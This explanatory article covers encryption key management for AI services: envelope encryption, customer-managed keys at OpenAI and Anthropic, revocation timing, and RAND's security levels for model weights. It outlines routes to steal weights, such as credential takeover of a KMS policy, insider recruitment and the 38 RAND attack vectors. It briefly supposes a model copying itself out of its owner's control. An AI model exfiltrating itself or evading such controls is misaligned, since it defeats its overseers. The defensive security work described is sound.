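# Cryptographic key management and customer-held keys for protecting AI models and their data

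## What needs protecting in an AI system, and how encryption keys work

Cryptographic key management is the work of creating, storing, using, replacing and destroying the secret keys used to encrypt and decrypt data. Encryption turns readable data (plaintext) into data that looks like random noise (ciphertext), and decryption uses the right key, a string of random bits, to turn it back. The encryption method is usually public, so secrecy depends on the key. *Recommendation for Key Management* (Barker and Barker, 2025), draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compares a key to the combination of a safe, since even a strong safe gives no protection against an adversary who knows the combination.

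AI services make it harder to decide who should hold the encryption keys. A bank that encrypts its own records on its own computers can decide alone. When the same bank sends a contract to a commercial language model, another company's model processes the text, often on computers owned by a third company, and each of the three has something it would rather keep from the other two.

### Parties, assets and harms

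*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security firm Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, distinguishes three parties. The model owner trained or adapted the model and owns its weights, the learned numbers that make it up. The data owner supplies the inputs and receives the outputs. The service provider runs the computers on which the model processes the data. Some providers rent out bare machines on which a model owner builds its own service; others sell answers from a model directly, as Amazon does through Bedrock and Google through Vertex AI. One organisation can fill several roles. A company that trains a model on its own records and runs it in its own building fills all three.

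The weights are the model owner's main asset. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the largest models have from hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights. At two bytes each, a trillion weights take up two terabytes, which fits on a single drive, and whoever copies the file can run the model. A fine-tuned model is one that someone has trained further on their own data, so its weights may belong to a customer and may carry traces of that data. The training data, users' prompts and the model's outputs also need protecting. Many services also keep a retrieval index, a searchable copy of a customer's documents from which the software picks passages to add to a prompt. Logs record what passed through the system, and backups can duplicate any of these assets. Logs and backups are easy to forget, but an unprotected backup of the weights exposes them even if the original is secure.

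Four kinds of harm can befall these assets:

- Theft is unauthorised copying for use: an intruder downloads a weight file and runs the model on rented machines.
- Disclosure means that the wrong person reads something, as when a support engineer comes across a patient's notes in a log of prompts.
- Poisoning is malicious change to data or weights. Someone might slip doctored records into a training set so that a fraud detector waves through payments from one account.
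- Loss of governance means losing the power to decide who uses an asset, where and for how long. A firm ends its contract, say, and finds that its documents are still in the provider's retrieval index in another country, with no way to make the provider stop using them.

The last case doesn't require anything to leak, so people who think of encryption only as a way to keep secrets tend to overlook it. *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a catalogue of security controls from the American research institute RAND, covers both theft of model weights, which can let someone replicate the model, and alteration, which may make the model perform worse or serve a targeted attack.

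Attackers differ in the access they start with. Outsiders have no legitimate access, so they get in through a software flaw or a stolen password. Insiders work for one of the three parties and already have some access. The provider is also a possible adversary, since its administrators can often shut down, duplicate or reconfigure a customer's machines even when they cannot log in to them. Suppliers make the chips, compilers and code libraries that everyone else builds on. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recall a 2016 conference talk which showed that tools for building supposedly secure programs were delivered over an unencrypted connection, so anyone with access to the network could have replaced them with malware. Government intelligence services break in as outsiders do, but with far more money, while courts and police can order a company to hand over what it holds.

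A measure that stops one of these attackers may do nothing to stop another. If a provider encrypts every disk in its data centre and keeps the keys, a burglar who steals a disk cannot read the data on it. But an employee with permission to use the keys can still read the data, and a court can still obtain it by ordering the provider to produce it.

### The basic tools

Symmetric encryption uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt. The usual algorithm is the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), often with a 256-bit key, and it is fast enough for very large files. Authenticated encryption adds a check value, so that if someone without the key alters the ciphertext, decryption fails with an error instead of yielding altered data.

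Public-key encryption uses a pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt. It is slow for bulk data, so its main use is to let two parties who have never met agree on a symmetric key.

A hash function condenses a file of any size into a short fingerprint of fixed length, and nobody can feasibly find two files with the same fingerprint. A digital signature is a value that the holder of a private key computes from data, usually from its hash. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the data and that it has not changed since. A signature does not conceal the data, so keeping a model secret also requires encrypting it.

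The "API key" that developers paste into their programs is a login credential, unlike the keys described above. An API, or application programming interface, is the channel through which one program calls another. The calling program sends the API key with each request so that the service can identify which account to serve and bill. Barker and Barker distinguish identity authentication, which establishes who is asking, from confidentiality, which keeps data unreadable to unauthorized people. A thief with a customer's API key can run queries at the customer's expense and reach whatever that account can reach, but cannot use the key to decrypt a stolen disk.

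Credentials still matter a great deal to encryption because organisations now keep their keys in a key management service (KMS), which stores keys and uses them to encrypt and decrypt data for callers that its policy allows. The KMS usually relies on a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that uses keys without letting them out and erases them if its sensors detect an attempt to open it. An attacker has little hope of copying a key from a well-built KMS, and so has strong reason to target the login of someone who may use it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that decryption then requires authorisation in the service's policy rather than "knowing the key". In their example, an attacker who takes over a model owner's administrator account on Amazon's cloud edits the policy to grant themselves permission to decrypt, then reads the weights without the key ever leaving the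 HSM.

### Envelope encryption

Nearly all cloud storage, and the customer-key options that AI companies sell, rely on an arrangement with two layers of keys. A data encryption key (DEK) encrypts the data. A key encryption key (KEK), held in a KMS, encrypts the DEK. Engineers call this second operation "wrapping" and the whole arrangement envelope encryption. Here is what happens to one contract that a law firm uploads, following the procedure in Google Cloud's *Envelope encryption*:

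1. Generate. The storage software creates a fresh random DEK for this contract.
2. Encrypt. It encrypts the contract with the DEK, typically using AES-256 in Galois/Counter Mode, a form of authenticated encryption: *ciphertext = Encrypt(DEK, contract)*.
3. Wrap. It sends the DEK to the KMS, which encrypts it under the KEK and returns the result: *wrapped DEK = Wrap(KEK, DEK)*. The contract stays where it was, and the KEK never leaves the KMS.
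4. Store. The software saves the ciphertext and the wrapped DEK side by side and erases the plain DEK from memory.
5. Unwrap. When a lawyer opens the contract, the software sends the wrapped DEK to the KMS. If the policy allows the request, the KMS returns the plain key: *DEK = Unwrap(KEK, wrapped DEK)*.
6. Decrypt. The software recovers the text, *contract = Decrypt(DEK, ciphertext)*, and erases the DEK again.

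The key can be stored safely beside the data it protects because the stored copy is encrypted, and nobody can use it unless the KMS decrypts it for them.

Providers differ in which system generates the DEK. *Generate data keys*, from Amazon's cloud division AWS, describes a procedure in which the KMS creates the DEK and returns two copies, one plain for immediate use and one wrapped for storage. The KMS then keeps no record of the DEK, so the caller must look after it. For business customers who bring their own KEK, OpenAI generates the DEK itself and asks the customer's KMS to wrap it.

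The second layer exists largely because of scale. Google's KMS accepts at most 64 kibibytes per request, which is enough for a key but far too little for a two-terabyte weight file. With envelope encryption, only the 32-byte DEK is sent to the KMS. Google also advises using a new DEK for every write and never using the same DEK for two users, so a leaked DEK exposes only one version of one item. A single KEK can wrap many DEKs, which gives the owner one place to grant or refuse access and see who requested it. However, anyone who gains use of the KEK can decrypt everything beneath it. Barker and Barker describe deeper hierarchies, in which a third key wraps the KEKs of several applications, and each layer still depends on the security of the layers above it. They advise keeping the topmost key offline if the storage system does not itself protect it, for instance in a safe that takes two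 people to open.

### The life of a key

NIST's guidance covers keys from creation to destruction. The account below draws on the sixth revision, by Barker and Barker. In spring 2026, NIST's *Key Management* site still listed that revision as a draft and the fifth, from May 2020, as the final version.

A key begins with a random bit generator, and the generator's quality matters because an attacker who can guess how a key was made doesn't need to break the encryption. Keys derived from passwords are the usual example of weak keys, because people choose from far fewer passwords than there are possible keys. Even so, Google's walk-through mentions deriving a data encryption key (DEK) from a password as one option. A new key starts in a "pre-activation" state, in which nobody may yet use it to protect data, and becomes active when its owner puts it to use.

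Backing up a key guards against loss but gives a thief another target, and no technology removes this trade-off. If the only copy of a KEK is lost, so is all the data it protects. Barker and Barker leave organisations to decide case by case whether to back up a key, but insist that backups be properly protected and that someone keep track of the copies. Their main rule for using keys is that each should have only one purpose. A key that encrypts data should not also sign documents, because the two uses can weaken each other and may need different lifetimes. They also recommend logging every access to a key, including failed attempts.

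Rotation means replacing a key with a new one. Each key has a "cryptoperiod", the span during which its owner authorises its use. For symmetric keys that wrap other keys during key exchange, Barker and Barker suggest a cryptoperiod of a day or a week if the key wraps very large numbers of keys, and up to two years if it wraps few. The old key may have to stay available for unwrapping for up to three more years. They call such figures rough orders of magnitude. The figures reflect the risk of someone getting unauthorised access to a key, which is higher over two years than over one, and have little to do with codebreaking. More frequent rotation is not always safer, because changing keys by hand can lead to mistakes.

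Envelope encryption makes routine key rotation quick, even for a two-terabyte weight file. The owner unwraps the file's DEK with the old KEK and wraps it again with the new one, without re-encrypting the file. After a break-in, rewrapping is not enough, because an attacker who has obtained the plain DEK can still decrypt the old ciphertext. The owner has to re-encrypt the data under a new DEK, though this does not protect copies the attacker has already taken.

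Revocation withdraws permission to use a key before it expires, for example because an employee has left or someone may have stolen the key. When several parties hold copies of a symmetric key, revoking it means telling all of them and trusting them to comply. A KMS can enforce revocation by refusing requests to use the key. According to AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys*, the refusals start almost at once, but they affect access to the data only when a program next needs the KEK. In AWS's example of a virtual disk attached to a running machine, the hardware keeps the plain DEK and uses it for every read and write without calling the KMS again. This can continue for months if the machine stays on, so the provider may still be able to read the data after a customer revokes the key.

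Destroying a key is irreversible, so it tends to involve a delay. AWS waits 30 days by default before deleting a key, and nobody can use the key during that time. Barker and Barker require the destruction of every copy of a secret key, with no recoverable trace, and warn that simple deletion may not achieve this because a key held in memory for a long time can leave a physical imprint. Properly destroying a KEK also makes every backup encrypted under it unreadable, including forgotten ones, provided that no one kept an unencrypted DEK or a decrypted copy of the data.

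### At rest, in transit and in use

Security engineers distinguish three states of data. Data at rest sits on a disk, where envelope encryption protects it. Data in transit moves across a network, usually inside a connection encrypted with TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol behind the padlock in a web browser. Data in use is in a processor or its memory while a program works on it. Encryption is mature and routine for data at rest and in transit, but AI services have trouble protecting data in use.

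A processor needs the weights and input in unencrypted form for inference, the running of a trained model to get an answer. A language model turns a prompt into numbers, multiplies them by its weights, adds up the products and repeats this through many layers. For example, a tiny piece of one layer with weights 2 and −1 and inputs 4 and 5 outputs 2 × 4 + (−1) × 5 = 3. Encrypting each of those four numbers with AES would turn it into a block of random-looking bits. Multiplying and adding the blocks would give a result that no key could turn back into 3, because AES doesn't preserve the arithmetic relationships between the numbers. The processor also produces the output in unencrypted form. Any passage that the software pulls from a retrieval index must be unencrypted too, since it becomes part of the prompt.

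Homomorphic encryption uses special schemes in which calculating on ciphertexts gives the ciphertext of the right answer, so a server could in principle run a model on a prompt it cannot read. As of June 2025, Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged such methods not yet mature enough for the scale and speed of AI inference, and they treated full decryption as a requirement. The alternative they describe leaves the data unencrypted inside the processor and uses special hardware to prevent the machine's operator from reading it.

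In an ordinary service without such hardware, the provider's computers hold readable prompts and weights whenever the model is answering, no matter who owns the keys. For example, when OpenAI's customers bring their own KEK, it always stays outside OpenAI's systems, but OpenAI asks the customer's KMS to unwrap the DEK and then decrypts the stored data itself. The customer can refuse later requests, but once it has granted one, what happens to the plaintext depends on OpenAI's software, staff and contractual promises.

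## The case for customers holding the keys to their own data

Banks, hospitals, law firms and public agencies are responsible for protecting other people's confidential information, and they remain responsible when they send it to an AI company. They want to use commercial models while keeping some control over the records the company stores as a result. They usually do this by controlling the key encryption key (KEK).

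Anthropic heard this case from many customers while designing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a scheme announced in September 2026 that lets business customers keep the logs used for safety monitoring in their own cloud accounts. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the company worked with more than 100 customers, in fields from finance and healthcare to law and the public sector, who wanted their data in infrastructure they control, "under their own encryption keys, access policies, and audit logging". Some of their reasons are administrative, since a firm has to notify clients and update contracts whenever it trusts another company with their data. Others are legal, since many of these firms work under rules about who may see privileged legal papers, non-public information or drug-safety reports. In Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise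 Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, Munish Kumar Sharma, chief information security officer at Wells Fargo, says, "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection." Endorsements in a product launch are good evidence of what large customers ask for but weak evidence that the product delivers it, for which the technical documentation is more useful.

### What control of the key offers

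Suppose a bank has two years of staff conversations stored with an AI company, then learns of a break-in there or ends the contract. If the AI company holds the keys, the bank can ask it to delete the data but has to trust that it did. If the bank controls the key encryption key (KEK), it can change one setting in its own key management service (KMS), and the stored conversations soon become unreadable whether or not the AI company cooperates.

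The KMS also records use of the key in a log that belongs to the bank and that the AI company cannot edit. If the log shows a burst of decryption requests at three on a Sunday morning, when nobody at the bank was working, the bank's security staff can ask about those specific requests.

A customer can revoke access permanently by destroying the key, which engineers often call crypto-shredding. This way, a hospital that must erase records after a fixed period doesn't have to rely on the provider to find every backup. According to the June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys*, backups and snapshots inherit the customer's key, so they become unreadable along with the originals.

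A customer's key limits the damage from only some breaches. It adds nothing against a thief who steals a disk, because the provider's own encryption already protects the data. It helps when someone copies the provider's storage and can also use the provider's own keys. That person has ciphertext and wrapped data encryption keys (DEKs), but can't unwrap the DEKs without a request to the customer's KMS under an identity that the customer's policy accepts. An intruder in the provider's live systems may be able to send such requests as the provider. The customer's key won't keep that intruder out, but the customer has a chance to notice the requests and block them.

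### Four degrees of control

By default the provider holds the key. AWS's *Encryption of custom models* explains that customers who fine-tune models on Amazon Bedrock cannot view, manage or use the default keys, or audit their use. Customers also don't have to do anything to protect these keys.

With a customer-managed key, the KEK is kept in a KMS account that the customer controls, and the customer permits the provider's service to use it. Google Cloud says its AI platform feels much the same to use with such a key, but the customer controls the key's location, rotation schedule and permissions. The degree of separation depends on who runs the KMS. A customer of OpenAI or Anthropic keeps the key with a cloud company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, so one company stores the data and another holds the key. On Bedrock, Amazon runs both the model service and the KMS, so a customer who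 distrusts Amazon as a whole benefits less, although the customer still sets the policy.

Customers can also hold the KEK in their own equipment, outside any cloud provider's control. AWS calls this an external key store. Its KMS forwards each request through proxy software to the customer's key manager. OpenAI describes the forwarding as an "extra hop" that it cannot see, so its own side doesn't change. The weak point is the connection, because nobody, including the customer's own staff, can unwrap a DEK while the proxy is unreachable. AWS's *Troubleshooting external key stores* covers failures to reach the proxy, among other problems.

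The strictest option is to encrypt data before it leaves the customer. 1claw, a small company that stores passwords and other secrets for AI agents, offers software that does this. Someone who breaks into 1claw's servers gets data under two layers of encryption, and its operators cannot read the secrets. But the agent needs the customer's key to use a secret, so the key has to be kept near the agent, and a thief who gets both the key and access to the account can read everything. 1claw advises that simpler controls are enough for most agents. The approach does not work for prompts, because a language model has to work on readable text.

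| Who controls the KEK | Who can decrypt the stored data | What stops working |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | The provider, at any time | Nothing |
| Customer, in a cloud KMS | The provider, for as long as the customer's policy allows it | Some features; all protected data if the customer disables or loses the key |
| Customer, in its own equipment | The provider, for as long as that equipment answers | The same, and access to protected data during any long outage of the equipment or the connection |
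| Customer, who encrypts before upload | Only the customer | Anything that needs the provider to read the data, including answers from a model |

Most of the products that AI companies sell fall in the second row, and the details differ enough to matter.

### OpenAI's Enterprise Key Management

OpenAI offers its version, Enterprise Key Management (EKM), for ChatGPT Enterprise and for developers who use its API. The KEK can sit with Amazon, Google or Microsoft, or, for API projects only, with Oracle. Setting it up on AWS takes four steps, according to instructions that OpenAI published in August 2026:

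1. The customer creates a new symmetric key in AWS KMS.
2. The customer writes a policy that permits two operations on this key, encrypt and decrypt.
3. The customer creates a role, which is a set of permissions that another account can temporarily take on, and attaches the policy to it. Only OpenAI's AWS identity may take on the role, and it must quote the customer's OpenAI organisation number when it does. Without the number, another OpenAI customer who learned the role's name might get OpenAI to use it on their behalf.
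4. The customer registers the key. OpenAI checks that it can reach the KMS, and the customer then creates a new API project tied to the key. For ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's staff switch the key on.

The customer never gives OpenAI permission to manage the key, so OpenAI cannot change the policy or delete the key. It can only ask the KMS to wrap and unwrap DEKs. OpenAI stores each wrapped DEK as metadata on the file it protects.

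According to a June 2026 version of OpenAI's *EKM Technical FAQ*, OpenAI's servers cache unencrypted DEKs in memory, never write them to storage, and check them against the customer's KMS every hour. Calling the KMS for every message would be slower and cost more, and any KMS fault would stop the service immediately. With the cache, the service can keep running through a short fault.

This design makes the audit log less detailed. A customer who expects one entry per message will see far fewer, with bursts when cached keys expire or when someone returns to a long conversation that needs many old DEKs. The log records when OpenAI used the key, but not how many conversations OpenAI's systems decrypted with a DEK they already had.

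In one answer in its FAQ, OpenAI says it replaces DEKs every 24 hours for encryption, but in another it says about every 60 minutes. A leaked DEK could expose a day's data or an hour's, depending on which figure is correct.

### Anthropic's customer-managed keys

Anthropic's option works on the same principle, with customers keeping the KEK in AWS KMS, Google Cloud KMS or Azure Key Vault. As of late November 2026, Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys* describes the option as available to eligible organisations that apply through their account team.

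Anthropic's setup uses slightly more elaborate permissions than OpenAI's. On AWS, the key policy in Anthropic's *Set up CMEK with AWS KMS* has three parts ("CMEK" stands for customer-managed encryption key). The customer's own account keeps full control. Anthropic's AWS identity may encrypt and decrypt, but only if each request includes the customer's organisation number as "encryption context", a label that the KMS binds to the ciphertext and requires again at decryption. Anthropic may also read the key's description. Anthropic's *Configure AWS KMS for CMEK* explained in June 2026 that this permission is separate because a request for a description carries no encryption context, so the condition would always block it.

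The same June guide warned customers against typing Anthropic's account number into AWS's key-creation form. The form is the obvious place for the number, but entering it there would let the whole Anthropic account perform a wider set of operations, with no condition attached. Anthropic's test of the key would still succeed, so the customer would get no sign that the policy was too permissive. The current instructions tell customers to leave that field empty and paste in the full policy. They also tell customers to use only the identity that Anthropic publishes, never one that arrives by email or chat, because a forged identity would let a stranger use the key.

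Once the policy is in place, the customer adds the key in Anthropic's console and runs the test, in which Anthropic encrypts and decrypts a sample. On the developer platform, the customer then attaches the key to a workspace (a subdivision of its account). On Claude Enterprise, the version for office staff, one key covers the whole organisation.

Anthropic's *What are customer-managed encryption keys (CMEK)?* states that the customer's cloud audit logs record every operation with the key. However, Anthropic's *Set up CMEK with Google Cloud KMS* notes that the relevant logs are off by default on Google's cloud, so customers who skip the step of turning them on will have no record of the key's use.

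Caching limits the log here as it does at OpenAI. If the DEK is already in memory, an Anthropic employee can read a conversation without creating a new log entry. Anthropic therefore runs a separate feed, *Access Transparency*, which it also switches on when it approves a whole organisation for customer-managed keys. As of November 2026, the feed lists the time, department and reason for each view by a member of staff, and the entry arrives within two business days. The feed covers prompts and responses sent through the API and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, but not Claude Enterprise users' chats or processing by automated systems.

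A cloud company writes the KMS log, while Anthropic writes the feed about its own staff. Anthropic is testing a signed version of the feed that lets it add entries but not change existing ones without detection. The signed version still could not reveal a view that was never recorded.

### An hour after noon

Revocation is the power customers value most, but caching delays it. For example, a law firm might disable its KEK at noon. If the provider's servers recheck each cached DEK with the KMS one hour after the last successful check, and drop it if the KMS refuses, a DEK checked just before noon stays usable until almost 1 p.m.

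- At 12:00 the KMS starts to refuse requests. A lawyer tries to open a conversation from last March. Its DEK is not in memory, the provider has to ask for it, and the conversation stays shut.
- At 12:10 the servers check a DEK that last passed at 11:10. The KMS refuses, and the conversations under that DEK become unreadable.
- At 12:30 a colleague is still working in a conversation whose DEK passed its check at 11:55. The text loads normally. The colleague adds a message, and the provider encrypts and saves it.
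- At 12:55 that DEK comes up for its check and fails. The conversation closes, and the message from 12:30 goes with it.
- By 13:00 no DEK that passed its check before noon is still in use.

Both companies' figures are consistent with this. OpenAI wrote in June that revocation typically takes effect within one hour, and Anthropic puts it at about an hour. The actual delay could be slightly longer because a key change takes a moment to spread through a cloud company's systems. An hour hardly matters when a contract ends, but it may matter a lot during a break-in, because an intruder with access to the provider's servers can spend that time copying any data the cached keys still decrypt, or copy the keys themselves. The customer also depends on the provider's software to discard expired keys as promised and cannot inspect the servers to check.

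API customers can at least check immediately whether their revocation has gone through, using a command that OpenAI describes in instructions from June 2026. After the hour, ChatGPT Enterprise users can no longer read or search old conversations or open the custom versions of ChatGPT that they built. API customers lose their old batch files, stored responses and fine-tuned models. Revocation has no partial setting, so a firm that wants to cut off one sensitive project and keep the rest must have put that project under a separate key beforehand.

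### What stays outside the key

A customer's key protects only data written after it takes effect. If a firm attaches a key to a workspace it has used for a year, that year of records remains encrypted with Anthropic's key, and destroying the new key won't affect them. Anthropic therefore recommends starting with a new workspace.

Some features are unavailable to customers who use their own key, and others store data that the key does not protect. OpenAI withholds features that are still in testing from customers who use EKM. In June 2026 Anthropic switched off the long-term memory of its hosted agents for workspaces with a customer's key. Other features kept running with their data outside the key, including the Workbench, where developers try out prompts. Caches, audit logs and anything kept for less than 24 hours also stayed outside. Excluding audit logs makes sense, because a company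 may have to produce them after it has revoked the key. But prompts typed into the Workbench are as likely to contain confidential text as any others. At that time Anthropic did not yet offer customer keys to organisations that had switched on its settings for HIPAA, the American law on the privacy of health records, though it planned to. This excluded hospitals, which have some of the strongest reasons to want a key. Anthropic's *API and data retention*, from December 2026, describes a more recent restriction on customers who use its newest models under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards without letting Anthropic store their prompts. For them, a customer-managed key turns off structured outputs, the feature that forces a model's answer into a fixed format that other software can read.

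Anthropic can also re-encrypt content outside the customer's key, for instance when a safety review confirms severely harmful material, so that an investigation can continue without the customer's permission. It calls such cases rare and reports each one in the customer's feed. In the June version of Anthropic's *Access Transparency*, this step always followed human review. By November, an automated safety system could start it too. Anthropic may keep flagged prompts and responses for up to two years. A customer who destroys its key therefore can't assume that everything it sent is gone, although the feed should list the messages Anthropic preserved this way.

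Key rotation does less than many customers probably expect. When a customer rotates its master key, OpenAI uses the new version for new data and leaves the old data as it was. The cloud KMS keeps the old version so that it can still unwrap old DEKs. This is suitable for routine rotation, but it doesn't help a customer who rotates the key after finding that an outsider had permission to use it. The outsider can keep unwrapping both old and new DEKs until the customer removes that permission.

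Replacing the key with a different one is harder still. Anthropic customers cannot remove or replace a key after attaching it because, according to Anthropic's *External Keys*, the data already stored needs that key for decryption. OpenAI treats a switch to another key as a revocation, after which people can read the workspace's new data but not its old data. It warns in particular about aliases, which are names that a customer can point at one AWS key and later at another. Pointing an alias at a new key looks like rotation but cuts off access to all earlier data.

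With OpenAI or Anthropic, a firm that wants to move its key from Amazon's cloud to Google's has to start a new workspace. Cryptography doesn't require this restriction, since a provider could rewrap the stored data encryption keys (DEKs) under the new key encryption key (KEK). Microsoft lets customers of Copilot Studio, its tool for building AI agents, swap keys on demand, according to its 2025 documentation.

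### Losing the data by losing the key

A customer that controls the key can also make its data unreadable by accident. Anthropic keeps no copy of the customer's key, so it cannot recover the data if the customer deletes the key. OpenAI wrote in June 2026 that it had no "backout plan" for customers who change their minds about using their own key. These customers can open a new workspace without a customer key, but their old data does not transfer.

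A cloud engineer clearing out keys that seem unused could erase a company's whole history with its AI provider, and so could an attacker. The key policy that Anthropic supplies gives the customer's own AWS account full control over the key, including the power to delete it. Someone who takes over an administrator's login to that account could schedule the key for deletion and demand money to cancel it. AWS imposes a waiting period before deletion, but this helps only if somebody notices in time. AWS's *Enable and disable keys* recommends disabling a key before deleting it and setting an alarm that goes off if anything still tries to use it.

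AWS describes disabling a key as temporary and easy to undo. But Anthropic warned in June that even disabling the key would make the protected data permanently inaccessible, though in its November overview it mentioned permanent loss only if the customer deletes the key. In its FAQ, OpenAI recommends testing revocation in a separate workspace, not one people rely on, because the test would make existing data permanently inaccessible. Nothing in the encryption itself should keep data unreadable once the same key is working again, but customers have little to gain from testing how the provider's software responds on live data when they can use a spare workspace at almost no cost.

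This risk weakens the case for customer-held keys at smaller organisations. A large bank has specialist staff to manage keys and can require two of them to approve any deletion. For a firm of twenty people, a disastrous mistake in its own cloud account may well be more likely than a theft from the provider's storage.

### Keys for a customer's own model

A company that fine-tunes a model on its own records owns tuned weights that may be worth more than any of its conversations with the model. If an insurer trains a model on 20 years of claims decisions, for example, the weights contain the insurer's expertise and possibly fragments of the claims, and they are stored on a cloud company's machines.

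On Bedrock, the insurer can encrypt such a model with its own KEK. The key policy alone doesn't give Bedrock standing access, so Bedrock requests a "grant" from the KMS, which permits particular operations on one key. AWS describes a primary grant that lasts as long as the model and secondary grants that each last for a single job, such as copying the model. If the insurer revokes the grant or removes Bedrock from the key policy, Bedrock can no longer access the model.

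The key also helps control which of the insurer's staff can run the model. Bedrock stores a small piece of ciphertext with the model and decrypts it to check that a caller has rights to the key. The insurer can therefore let its data scientists create and encrypt models, and give its claims handlers only permission to decrypt, which is enough to run a model. AWS also recommends a condition that limits the key to requests made through Bedrock, so that nobody with these permissions can use the key directly.

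AWS's *Encryption of imported custom models* describes the customer's key as a second layer on top of Amazon's own. This applies to models that customers import, such as modified versions of the openly published Llama and Mistral models. Anyone trying to read the stored weights would need to use both keys.

Encryption cannot stop the model from repeating what it learned. AWS warns that fine-tuned models can reproduce some of their training data in their answers. A claims handler authorized to use the insurer's model might ask an innocent question and get back a line from a real customer's file. AWS advises filtering out confidential records before training. If the model has already been trained on them, the remedy is to delete it, remove those records from the data and train again.

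### The objection from plain text

A customer's key doesn't prevent the provider's computers from reading prompts while answering them. A critic might say that the arrangement only appears to protect the data, since the company the customer wants to guard against still sees everything.

Defenders of customer keys reply that the aim is control over stored data, and that most of the data an intruder could steal is in storage. If a firm sends 10,000 prompts a day and each takes 30 seconds to answer, an average of three or four are being processed at any moment. If the provider keeps prompts for 30 days, 300,000 are in storage. An intruder who copies an unprotected archive therefore gets a month of the firm's prompts, far more than the handful visible in a single look at the live servers. Anthropic keeps certain transcripts of business customers' sessions much longer, for six years by default.

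The reply is sound, but it doesn't explain why the provider should store the data at all. Under zero data retention (ZDR), the provider keeps no prompts or responses after answering, so there is nothing for a key to protect. Customers on Anthropic's developer platform must choose between the two, because a workspace with a customer's key has to retain data. ZDR is the simpler protection where it is available and the customer has no use for stored conversations, and it leaves no key to lose. Many customers do want the history, though, or need features that depend on storage, such as fine-tuning. Anthropic also retains data from its most capable models for 30 days for safety monitoring, unless the customer has a special arrangement. In all these cases the provider stores data, and a customer's key is a real improvement on the provider's.

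Holding the keys still gives customers better protection against theft from storage, a provider that is slow to delete data, and a contract that ends badly. It gives much less protection against a dishonest employee or an intruder who can watch the live service, because that person can copy the text as it passes through memory. Of the four degrees of control, only encryption before upload keeps such a person out, but it also prevents the model from reading the text.

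## The case for model owners controlling the keys to model weights

The owner of a stolen AI model cannot undo the theft by changing a password or revoking a key. The thief can run the model outside the owner's rules and monitoring and pass copies on to others. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) starts from this problem. A single file of weights holds the result of training that reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that expense and needs only the computing power to run the model, which RAND put in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and the model's architecture, which the thief may be able to infer from the weights. Citing news reports about models from Meta and Mistral, RAND said that at least one leading model, and arguably two, had already leaked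 irreversibly.

The owner therefore wants to control every place where anyone can decrypt the weights, because one poorly protected copy undoes the protection of all the others. The banks and law firms in the previous section ask for less, since they accept that the provider's computers process their text unencrypted while answering. A model owner that rents computers would like to keep the weights secret from the company operating those computers, even while the model is running.

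The argument applies only to weights that the owner keeps private, since guarding copies of a published model achieves nothing. RAND focused on weights partly because they are easier to guard than the ideas behind them. Many engineers need to know a model's architecture and can remember it, but few need to read the weights directly, and nobody can memorise two terabytes of numbers.

### Thirty-eight ways to steal a model

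RAND's researchers interviewed about 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 "attack vectors", or routes to the weights, in nine groups. Four involve running unauthorised code and four exploit stolen or guessed credentials. Four more undermine the access-control system, and three bypass it, for example through a forgotten copy with weaker protection. Five are specific to AI, including imitating a model by collecting its answers. Three reach data or networks that should be inaccessible, for instance by picking up faint radio signals from equipment. Seven are physical, from planting a small device to a military takeover of the building. Three go through suppliers, and five target people or the organisation itself, for example through bribery, extortion or getting an agent hired.

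Very few of these routes require breaking a cipher. An attacker can instead run code on a server that has already decrypted the weights, or recruit an engineer with permission to use the key. RAND points out that recruiters needn't say whom they work for. A foreign agent can pose as a campaigner for openness when approaching an employee who thinks the company is too secretive.

The experts scored how feasible each route was for five classes of attacker. Eight routes were probably infeasible for the three weaker classes but feasible for the two stronger ones, which consist mainly of state agencies. RAND then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, one for each class, and listed the measures it thought each level needed. The measures for encryption and keys become much stricter at the higher levels.

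| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main demands on encryption and keys |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | At least 128-bit encryption in storage and over untrusted networks |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | 256-bit encryption in storage; all keys in a key management service (KMS) |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Keys on dedicated machines that no other organisation shares; two people to approve changes to sensitive code |
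| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | A key created and kept only inside protected hardware, which runs only audited, signed code |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | No alternative way to retrieve the key; weights on a fully isolated network or inside a device that cannot output them |

The protected hardware at SL4 is a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area of a computer designed so that the machine's operator cannot read its memory.

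The levels are based on expert judgement, and the experts agreed much less about the upper levels than the lower ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND called the lists a rough guide, not a standard, and wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

### The draft standard for SL5

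The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, has since begun turning the top level into detailed requirements. Its preliminary *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. It also counts a model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider, but leaves measures aimed specifically at that threat to later versions. The contributors acknowledged include security chiefs from OpenAI and Anthropic, who don't necessarily endorse all of it.

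The draft covers measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, so that AI companies could reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 if they chose to. The weights would stay in "weight enclaves", which are isolated, single-site networks with no internet connection. Operations on protected models, or on the keys that guard them, would be the first candidates for two-person approval. For operations on weights, at least one approver must be a custodian from the most thoroughly vetted tier of staff.

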